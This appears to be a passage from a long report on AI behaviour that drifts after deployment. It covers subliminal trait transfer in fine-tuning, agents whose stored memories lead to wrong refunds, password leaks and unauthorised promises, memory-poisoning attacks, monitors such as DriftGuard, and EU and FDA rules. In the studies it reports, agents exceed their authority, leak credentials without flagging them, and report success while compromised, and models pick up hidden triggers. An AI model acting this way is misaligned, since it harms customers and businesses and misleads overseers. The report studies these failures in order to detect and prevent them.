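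Sharing a base model isn't enough to produce the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak or absent when the adapter was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues used LoRA for their open models. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't say whether the same limit applies to the GPT results.

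Nief and colleagues also found that the learned preference depended on using the same system prompt as in training. Qwen originally named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with its usual system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it named them in up to 50.4%. With an empty system prompt, the same student model named them in only 12.9%. A tester who used a different system prompt could miss the preference.

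Later studies extend the effect, but these conditions still apply. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can also get better at counting letters, and can pick up a tendency to hack in simulated tasks and a hidden response to a trigger, but that the effect depends on the precise setup. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers only teachers and students that started from the same checkpoint. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that habits which arise naturally may spread differently from the preferences that researchers deliberately gave its teachers.

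### What a filter for creature words can miss

In the goblin case, OpenAI found the words in GPT-5.5's training examples, and removing those examples takes away the most obvious way to learn the habit. But the number experiments show that data without a listed word can still teach a model a preference for it. A longer blocklist would not help, because the number sequences contain no words.

A more sophisticated filter may not help much either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a teacher with a preference from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but nobody could design it to look for a particular number, because the researchers found none that stood for the preference.

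Filtering still works better for some things than for others. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for dangerous biology did lower their models' scores, probably because a model has to get facts from its data. A preference for a word is a much simpler change, and a copy of the same model may need only a little training to acquire it.

It is unclear whether any of this happened at OpenAI. In its account, OpenAI didn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from the same base model as GPT-5.4, or whether training on the filtered data still led the model to mention goblins. The experiments also used teacher models that researchers had told to be obsessed with something, whereas OpenAI's models only mentioned goblins more often than usual.

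A developer can test whether filtered answers still pass on the habit by training two small student models, one on filtered answers from the model with the habit and one on answers from a model without it, and counting how often each uses the word. The test should include the system prompt used in training, because the habit may appear only under that prompt. Generating the examples with a model from another family would probably prevent the habit from passing through text that doesn't contain the word, but the new model could still learn it from any uses of "goblin" left in the text.

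## Agents that store what they learn, 2025 to 2026

The goblin habit was in the weights of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI had to change its training to remove it. An agent with persistent memory can develop a habit while its weights stay the same. When a new request arrives, the software searches the agent's notes on earlier tasks for a few that resemble the request and adds them to the model's input, where they influence the model's answer or action.

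Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, write this as

*y* ~ π(· | *x*, *r*(*x*, ℓ)),

where *x* is the request, π the model, *r*(*x*, ℓ) the notes that the software finds after ℓ earlier interactions, and *y* an answer drawn from the model's probabilities. As ℓ grows, the same request can bring up different notes and so get a different answer, although π hasn't changed.

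Some agents read and edit their notes directly, without a search step. For example, OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer with access to files and passwords, keeps its notes in plain text files.

### How one mistaken refund becomes a habit

Suppose an online shop gives refunds for 30 days. A customer reports that a pair of headphones broke after 45 days, and the shop's assistant refunds the money by mistake. The assistant then stores the note "Customer reported faulty headphones. Issued refund. Rating: 5 out of 5."

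The note is accurate and polite, and no blocklist would match it. But it leaves out that the refund broke the shop's rule.

Each week, 100 other customers report faults after the deadline. If the search finds the note for half of them and the assistant copies the refund in 40% of those cases, the shop pays 20 wrong refunds a week, or $600 at $30 each. Each refund also produces another note with a high rating, so the search finds such notes more and more often.

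The effect is stronger if the software also shows the assistant how often each action has earned a top rating. Explaining the returns policy might have a 60% success rate, while giving a refund has succeeded in one case out of one and, a week later, in 21 out of 21. Because the ratings measure only whether customers were pleased, this record can look like stronger evidence for giving refunds than it is. Users' thumbs-ups had the same limitation when they helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

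Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw something similar in a customer service simulation. One AI model played the customers, another played the service agent, and a third gave each of the agent's answers a score and a comment, which were stored in the agent's memory. The simulation ran for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave the agent ten test requests.

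The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe answers jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The researchers inferred from the logs that it then associated refunds with high ratings, which plausibly explains the jump. They could have tested this by deleting the record of that refund and rerunning the simulation from round 50. There were only ten test requests, so each changed answer moves the share of unsafe answers by 10 percentage points.

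### Copying what worked before

For a more controlled test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw records of three successful and three unsuccessful past interactions before it answered a new request. Following the most successful past action would harm the user or the company. Seven leading models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of cases on average, but gave none without the records. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest. In one case, a user had been shot, and Gemini offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

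The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the 71.8% measures how readily models copy a misleading history, not how often one arises in practice.

Notes about ordinary work also affected how a coding agent responded to dangerous requests. The agent, based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and stored its strategies. Shao and colleagues then asked it for 160 pieces of malicious code, with and without these notes:

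| | Without notes | With notes | With notes and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its memories only as reference material and to decide independently. It cut the average rate of unsafe answers in the 40 written cases from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is a useful gain for such a short warning but far from a complete fix.

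It is less clear whether the content of the notes caused the drop in refusals. The prompt without notes was a single sentence describing a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with notes was much longer and encouraged the agent to learn from earlier successes. A test with equally long notes about something else would have shown how much of the drop came from the extra text.

### More notes, more violations

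Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied whether harmless notes can cause trouble just by accumulating. They show that counting violations over time cannot answer this question. They had agents answer 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, covering January 2000 to August 2001. Violations accumulated both for agents with memory and for one without, because Enron was heading for collapse and the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

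The researchers therefore kept the requests fixed and varied only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions, froze the memory and gave the agent a probe set of 40 requests without letting it store anything new. They repeated this after 400 interactions, 600 and so on. They also had the same model answer each request without memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if all three of these conditions held:

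- an AI judge found the answer with memory unsafe, for instance because it leaked private information or made an unauthorised promise
- the judge found the answer without memory safe
- the unsafe content could have come from a retrieved note

They used the Enron emails and two invented sets of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar's office. They tried eight memory designs, which differed in how long they kept messages, how widely they searched and how much they summarised.

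Violations usually became more common as memory grew. Designs that searched the whole history for related messages reached rates of about 30% to 50% on the invented messages. The rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20% with a short-term memory that favoured recent messages. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, at roughly 5% to 15%. Shuffling the earlier messages changed the results for some designs but did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

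Designs that summarised heavily tended to do worse. In one example, an agent processed two authorised emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another promising a colleague £25,000. It stored a summary that European staff receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent answered, "You will receive £20,000." Neither email contained that figure, and nobody had authorised the promise.

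The reported rates are too high to serve as estimates for everyday use. The researchers chose their main probe set from harmless requests that had already led to a violation in a pilot run. A random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The judge also raised many false alarms. A person who checked 855 pairs of answers found that only 81 of the 161 violations the judge had attributed to memory were real, though it had missed none. The judge's precision was 67% on the Enron emails, 62% for the medical practice and only 29% for the registrar.

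Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise all the rates equally and so can't produce a false trend. That is probably true of most of the errors, but the judge sometimes mistook a person's own data for someone else's, and an agent with more notes has more chances to mention such data. The researchers don't report error rates for different amounts of memory, which would show whether the errors affect the trend.

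They tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, without a judge, by putting unique strings in place of real passwords and searching the agent's replies, files and activity log for them. Each of 20 tasks involved a note the agent had written earlier, such as instructions for running a script, and following the note would expose a password. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated developer notes.

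The leak rate rose with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six of 20) on SecLaw.

The dangerous note was the same throughout, so the unrelated notes must have made the agents more likely to follow it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory dilutes the safety instructions, and that routine mentions of configurations make handling passwords seem normal. They did not test these explanations separately, for example by adding equally long notes about cooking. A reviewer who read the added notes one by one would have found nothing wrong with them.

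### Finding the note responsible

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that runs before the agent answers. It compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved notes. It caught 97% of the violations in the medical messages and 98% in the registrar's, but the published scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its warnings were correct. The monitor would probably miss the shop's refund note, because that note closely matches the request.

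In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to measure what each note does. In their example, an agent retrieves five notes while booking a flight. One note has odd wording and scores high on several common warning signs but is harmless. Another looks routine but supplies a payment address that belongs to an attacker. The agent uses the address and leaks the customer's login details while reporting a successful booking.

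A direct way to find the culprit is to take away one note at a time and repeat the task. Pan and colleagues do almost this, but they have a language model rewrite the note to remove any harmful instruction, because deleting it would also remove useful facts. For each note, the procedure is:

1. Return the agent and its tools to their state just before an action.
2. Let the agent finish the task with the original notes.
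3. Return to the same point, replace the one note with its rewritten version and let the agent finish again.
4. Record whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.
5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result for each of these effects.

An attack counts against the note only if it succeeded with the original version and failed with the rewritten one, because an attack that succeeds with both did not depend on the original version.

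This is too slow for a live service. If an agent takes ten actions and retrieves four notes before each, testing every note once requires 40 replays, and most of them involve several further actions. The replays also need a simulated environment, or the agent might send real payments again.

DriftGuard does the replays in advance and trains a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict their results. During a live task, this model receives the request, the actions so far and the retrieved notes, and estimates the probability of each of the four effects. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rewrites the note before the agent uses it.

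Pan and colleagues tested the predictions on three collections of tasks with planted notes. The table shows how many harmful notes DriftGuard caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the others. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 a few examples and asked it to rank the notes by risk. The last column gives precision, calculated from the published figures.

| Test set | Share of notes that were harmful | Caught by Claude Opus 5 | Caught by DriftGuard | DriftGuard's precision |
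|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 53% | 67% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 56% | 73% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 40% | 55% | 19% |

DriftGuard clearly outperformed a much larger model that had not learned from replays, but most of its flags were still false alarms. Its predictions became considerably worse when the researchers removed the record of the agent's earlier actions, which supports their view that a note can't be judged by its wording alone.

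In a separate test, DriftGuard defended agents against three kinds of attack on three other sets of tasks. The attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and 3% to 6% with DriftGuard, compared with 7% to 14% for the best competing method. The agents also completed more of their tasks. The thresholds were low, and on one set of tasks the software rewrote any note with an estimated risk of 3.3% or more. Task success collapsed when the threshold was lowered towards zero and nearly every note was rewritten, so false alarms do harm the agents' work.

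DriftGuard added an average of 1.52 seconds per task, about 80% of it for rewriting. The best competing method added 6.19 seconds. Replaying the tasks directly took about 20 times as long as DriftGuard.

All these tests used planted notes. The refund note is an honest mistake and contains no instruction, so it is unclear what the rewriting model would remove. DriftGuard also learns from replays that change one note at a time. Once the shop's assistant has 21 similar refund notes, rewriting any one of them may change nothing, so each would appear harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture how notes act together.

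### Sources, review, expiry and deletion

Abbas and colleagues recommend treating an agent's memory like any other store of sensitive data, with rules for what the agent may write, who may retrieve it, how long it stays and how someone can delete it. They don't measure how well such rules work, and neither do the other three papers, but the experiments give some idea of what each rule can do.

Recording each note's source would help most against leaks and deliberate attacks. If every note carries the name of the patient it concerns, the software can refuse to retrieve it for anyone else. If a user plants false information, the operator can find and remove everything from that user. This is harder with summaries, which may combine several people's messages, so the agent would have to store a list of sources with each one. Recording sources would not expose the problem with the refund note,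 which came from a genuine customer.

A reviewer could stop the agent from saving the refund note, but only by checking the purchase date and the shop's policy as well as the text. If 5,000 conversations a day each produce a note and each check takes 30 seconds, review takes about 42 hours of work a day. The shop could review only notes about actions that cost money and save the rest automatically.

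Al-Tawaha and colleagues' results give some indirect support for letting notes expire, since growing history affected the short-term memory least. But expiry also deletes useful notes, such as a customer's preferred delivery address. And the refund habit can survive a 30-day expiry, because the assistant writes new refund notes every week.

Deletion has the same problem. Removing the original note leaves the 20 notes that followed from it and any summaries the agent has made of them. If the shop has since trained a model on those conversations, the habit may also be in that model's weights.

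Running a probe set with and without memory would reveal the habit, whatever the notes look like. The shop could ask for a refund after 45 days, once with the current memory and once with none. If the assistant grants the refund only when it has its memory, the notes are the cause, though the test doesn't show which ones. The agent must not store anything during the test, or the probes will become part of its memory. The tests also have to be frequent, because in Shao and colleagues' simulation the behaviour changed within ten rounds. Saving a copy of the memory after each successful test lets the shop restore it later, as a checkpoint does for weights.

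### Are notes easier to correct than weights?

Abbas and colleagues suggest keeping new information in memory first, watching how the agent uses it, and retraining the model only on what proves stable. This makes sense for facts such as a supplier's address, which someone can correct in a minute. If nobody has retrained the model, emptying the memory also restores the original behaviour completely, but the agent loses everything useful it has stored.

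A habit is harder to correct, because it can rest on many notes that are individually accurate. To find them, someone has to read records of customers' complaints or patients' illnesses. Automatic checks reduce how much people have to read, but they can send the data to more places. For example, a clinic that ran its agent on its own computers and used DriftGuard as Pan and colleagues did would send flagged notes to OpenAI's model for rewriting. Records of each note's source make deletion easier, but they also link the note to a person. Leaving the notes alone isn't safe either, since Abbas and colleagues cite research in which attackers extracted private information from an agent's memory just by querying it.

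Short expiry times and narrow retrieval protect privacy better than inspection does, because they reduce the amount of data that anyone can see. But keeping less data also leaves the operator with less to examine when something goes wrong.

Deleting the refund notes doesn't recover the money. To find the affected customers, the shop needs a log of which notes the assistant retrieved before each action. Even with that log, a refund that followed a retrieved note may have been due anyway. Replaying the task without the notes could help tell whether they made a difference, and the time this takes matters less in an investigation than in a live chat. But the shop can do this only if it has kept the original conversation, the notes as they were that day and the same version of the model.

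## How monitoring is organised in production

An assistant's behaviour depends on at least four things that can change separately: the model, the system prompt, the blocklist and the persistent memory. A company needs records of all four to trace a fault. If an online shop changed both the model and the prompt last week, and its log contains only dates and replies, nobody can tell from it which change made the assistant start promising free returns.

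### From log to decision

A useful log entry contains a version number for each of the four parts, the notes the assistant retrieved, the draft before filtering, any blocklist matches and the reply the customer saw. It should also include the customer's language and chosen settings, because a fault may be confined to one group. Most of GPT-5.4's goblins, for example, appeared with one personality. With a hosted model, the shop should also log the results of a regular outside test, since the provider can replace the model without changing its name.

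An engineer can use the version numbers to look for the cause. The engineer runs the probe set on the current system and then four more times, each with one part set back to its earlier version. If the promise of free returns disappears only with the old prompt, the new prompt is the likely cause. If two changes are each enough to cause the fault, none of the four reversals will remove it, and the engineer has to try reversing two parts at a time.

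Probe sets should run whenever the model, prompt or blocklist changes. They should also run on a regular schedule, because an agent's memory changes with every conversation.

People still have to read some of the replies, including ones the filter let through, because reading only flagged replies can't reveal how many unwanted ones it missed. Suppose the shop sends 100,000 replies a day and its filter flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read 200 flagged replies and find that 120 are unwanted. They also read 300 unflagged replies and find 3 unwanted ones. At those rates, about 600 of the flagged replies and 990 of the other 99,000 are unwanted. The filter's precision is 60%, but its recall is only 38% (600 out of 1,590).

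The recall estimate is rough. Finding 3 unwanted replies in 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts recall between 17% and 75%. To narrow the range, the shop has to pay people to read many more replies, nearly all of them harmless.

When a figure crosses its limit, the alarm should go to a named person with the authority to act, with a deputy for nights and holidays. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another found it unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly.

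The owner of the alarm can correct the fault, restrict what the system does, or roll it back. The quickest response is often not the lasting repair:

| Fault | First response | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|
| A new checkpoint gives the wrong returns deadline | Return to the previous checkpoint | Correct the training data and test again |
| Stored notes lead to wrong refunds | Require a person's approval for refunds | Remove the notes or restore an earlier copy of the memory |
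| A blocklist entry stops harmless replies | Record its matches without blocking them | Narrow the entry or delete it |
| Training rewards a rude nickname | Block the nickname in finished replies | Change the reward and filter the training data |

### Trial releases and rollback

A probe set contains only questions that somebody thought of, so a new version can pass it and still fail with customers. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning systems, argues that a fixed test set isn't enough for a model that engineers retrain to keep up with a changing world. They also have to try the model on live data. They can limit the damage by doing this in stages:

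1. Run the new version on copies of live requests, without showing its replies to customers or letting it carry out any actions.
2. Let the company's own staff use it.
3. Give it to 1% of customers, chosen at random, and keep each of them on the same version throughout.
4. Extend it to 10%, then 50%, then everyone, as long as the figures stay within limits that the company set beforehand.
5. Keep the old version ready to run until the new one has been in full use for some time.

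Assigning versions by customer rather than by message matters most for systems with memory. If one customer's messages went to both versions, each version would read notes the other had written, and the comparison would be much less informative.

A small trial reveals large faults quickly but can miss small ones. Suppose customers normally complain about 1% of replies. With 1% of the shop's traffic, the new version writes 1,000 replies a day, so about 10 complaints a day are normal. If the new version triples the rate, the shop gets about 30 and can stop the trial the next morning. If the rate rises only to 1.2%, the shop needs about 23 days of data for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold. With 10% of the traffic, it needs about two and a half days. Even that is too long for a company that releases a new checkpoint several times a day, as Cursor has done.

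The limits should also cover faults that please customers, such as flattery or a mistaken refund. An employee could check a sample of refunds from each version against the shop's rules.

After the shop returns to an earlier checkpoint, any notes that the faulty version wrote are still in memory, and the restored model will read them. The faulty version's conversations may also be in the data for the next round of training. The shop can find both by the version number in the log, delete the notes and exclude the conversations. It should practise the whole procedure before it needs it, since even OpenAI's urgent rollback of GPT-4o took about a day.

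### Adding, testing and retiring blocked words

A blocklist needs the same care as any other part of the software, because a single new entry can stop thousands of harmless replies. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to stop calling the delivery firm "the snails", but the shop also sells garden supplies. It can proceed as follows:

1. The person who proposes the entry records the reason for it, who is responsible for it and when to review it.
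2. An engineer searches last month's unfiltered drafts for the word and reads a sample of the matches.
3. The engineer writes two sets of test sentences, one that the filter must block and one that it must let through.
4. The filter records matches for a week without blocking them.
5. If the matches look right, the filter starts blocking, first in the trial group.
6. On the review date, the person responsible keeps, narrows or removes the entry.

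In step 2, the engineer finds 400 drafts with "snails" and reads 100 of them. Of these, 70 are about snail bait and 30 use the nickname, so the entry would have a precision of 30%. The engineer tries longer phrases instead, such as "the snails have your parcel". These match 100 drafts, of which 95 use the nickname, so precision rises to 95%. The month's drafts contained about 120 uses of the nickname, so recall is about 79%. The remaining uses will reach customers, which is acceptable for a silly nickname but wouldn't be for a slur.

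After the entry goes live, the filter can still run through the test sentences automatically whenever someone changes the list or the matching software. If an update makes the filter match parts of words again, the sentence about a delivery to Scunthorpe will fail the test before a customer notices the problem.

Removing an entry is harder than adding one, because nobody gets into trouble for leaving a word on a list. An entry with no matches for three months may be unnecessary, or the model may now use a different spelling. It may also be a rare slur that would be very embarrassing if it appeared, in which case the company should keep it. Otherwise, the company can switch the entry back to only recording matches and search the drafts for similar expressions before deleting it. China's standard for generative AI, which sets a minimum list length and calls for weekly updates, encourages companies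 to add words but gives them no reason to remove any.

### What practitioners told NIST

There is little public evidence on how well companies do any of this. The report by Rao and colleagues is the broadest recent source. They wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, the US government's standards institute, which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with government staff and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the statements they collected into six categories of monitoring:

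- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operation: whether the service runs steadily
- human factors: how people and the system affect each other, including sycophancy
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether the system follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: wider effects on people

The report records what practitioners think and does not test any method. It isn't a survey, so it can't show what share of companies keep logs or run probe sets. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as working for companies that deploy or distribute AI systems. Some chose several roles. The views may therefore reflect research more than daily operations. The review included papers only up to June 2025, so it leaves out Cursor's account of live retraining and most of the studies of agents with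 memory.

Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale and how large a deviation should trigger action. The correct answers needed to measure errors after release are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to a paper that Rao and colleagues quote.

One participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when companies act on it more quickly. Suppose the shop adjusts its prompt every time the assistant's refund rate rises. A chart of the refund rate will look flat, even though whatever pushes it up is getting stronger. To see the underlying drift, the engineer has to record each correction on the same chart or rerun some requests with the original prompt.

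Another participant thought companies were paying too little attention to the feedback loop between people and AI systems. One difficulty is that the users who give feedback are not typical. Participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. At Meta, by contrast, hearts often came from people saying a friendly goodbye. A company that retrains on either kind of feedback alone will get a distorted picture, and combining the two won't necessarily correct it.

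Participants also had trouble logging systems that run on many machines. A single answer may involve a search server, a memory store, a model at another company and a filter, each with its own log. Giving every request a number that all of them record makes it possible to combine the logs later. But Rao and colleagues also describe cases where no such log exists, such as when employees use AI services through personal accounts.

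One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", but nobody settled how often to monitor. Different checks may need different schedules because their costs differ. A one-letter test of a hosted model costs cents per year and can run hourly, while a human review of 300 replies might be affordable once a week. Some checks should be triggered by events, such as a new checkpoint or a sudden rise in complaints, instead of running on a fixed schedule. A fixed interval is also a poor choice if the system can change and change back between checks. For example, a monthly probe set would have missed the few days for which OpenAI's GPT-4o update was live.

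Responsibility is unclear partly because several companies share a system. The shop sees complaints that may never reach the developer, but it lacks access to the developer's model weights. Rao and colleagues quote one paper's finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. A contract can require the developer to announce model changes and the shop to report faults, but participants pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents. One also doubted that customers would pay for monitoring unless they had asked for it.

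Participants warned of two ways a monitoring programme can go wrong even with willing staff. The first is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people come under pressure to improve it. For example, a team whose bonus depends on a low number of blocklist matches can reach its goal by shortening the blocklist. The second is the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to get. Counting words is easy, so a company may track swearing in detail but collect no data on bad advice.

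### Privacy and aggregate monitoring

Finding out why an assistant behaves as it does usually requires someone to read its conversations, in which people may discuss their illnesses, debts and marriages. Removing names only partly protects their privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's actions could let an outsider identify the agent's user. They also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which most automatic detectors of personal data missed sensitive material such as sexually explicit stories. A company may also have promised its business customers not to share their data, which can prevent it from passing a log to the model's developer.

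Anthropic's Clio uses language models to summarise conversations and sort them into groups, so that staff can study patterns of use with less need to read individual transcripts. They might learn that many people ask for help with tax returns, for instance, without seeing anyone's income. The method is suited to tracking changes in what users want.

Rao and colleagues quote several limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. Clio can't determine for certain why a user made a request, or observe the full effects of the answers on society. What it finds in conversations with Claude may not apply to other AI systems, whose users and abilities differ. The developers also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A tool that reports only groups of at least 1,000 conversations protects individuals well, but it hides a fault that affects 200 people or merges it into a larger group. Lowering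 the minimum to 50 would reveal the fault, but also more about the people affected.

Aggregate tools are also better at finding topics than at finding the assistant's habits. A summary such as "Customers ask about late parcels" doesn't show whether the assistant said "snails" in those conversations. A company can get around this by counting listed words automatically and storing only the totals, but it again has to know which words to count.

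A company can use both kinds of access. Most staff see only totals and groups. When an alarm goes off, the owner can ask for a limited number of relevant conversations, with a recorded reason and a date for deleting the copies. The shop still has to decide how long to keep the originals, since it can't investigate a wrong refund without them.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on providers (the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name) when their systems are "high-risk". High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and marking exams. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. An ordinary AI shop assistant or coding tool normally isn't high-risk, so these rules don't cover most of the systems that have caused trouble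 by learning from users.

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops and to address any that remain. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, if a recruitment program learns from its own past selections and rejects applicants over 50, it gets no data showing that they would have done the job well.

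The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone this part from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. There is therefore no experience yet of how authorities will enforce Article 15(4).

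*Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, such monitoring is key to dealing in time with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

It is less clear when this duty starts. The July amendment did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the article as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the duty probably has little effect so far, because providers would be monitoring compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also largely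 exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also removed the European Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers of recruitment software will then have three months to use it before the main requirements apply to them. The European Union expects the change to let companies fit monitoring to their own organisation, but it will make their plans harder to compare.

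Whether a system that learns counts as a new system depends on whether it has undergone a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A provider that retrains its model every month can therefore describe in advance the retraining and the limits its results must stay within, but it can't plan for habits that nobody expected the model to learn.

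### The FDA's advance plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has developed this idea further. A manufacturer normally needs permission for important changes to an approved device. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for future changes to the AI software together with the device itself. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists the three parts of such a plan:

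- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each of them, including how the manufacturer will handle data and retrain the model
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining with images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the retrained model passes, the company can release it without a new application. The company would still need a new application if it wanted the software to look for tumours as well.

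Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the FDA's guidance, point out that even a listed change has to follow the plan exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective. This strictness makes sense for a fracture detector, because people can count its errors. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because its next fault may be one that no test in the plan measures.

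The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who examined AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most manufacturers did not use a plan. They called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices. For much of that period, though, manufacturers had no final guidance, and some may not have intended to change their software. The study also doesn't show whether devices with a plan became better or safer after they changed.
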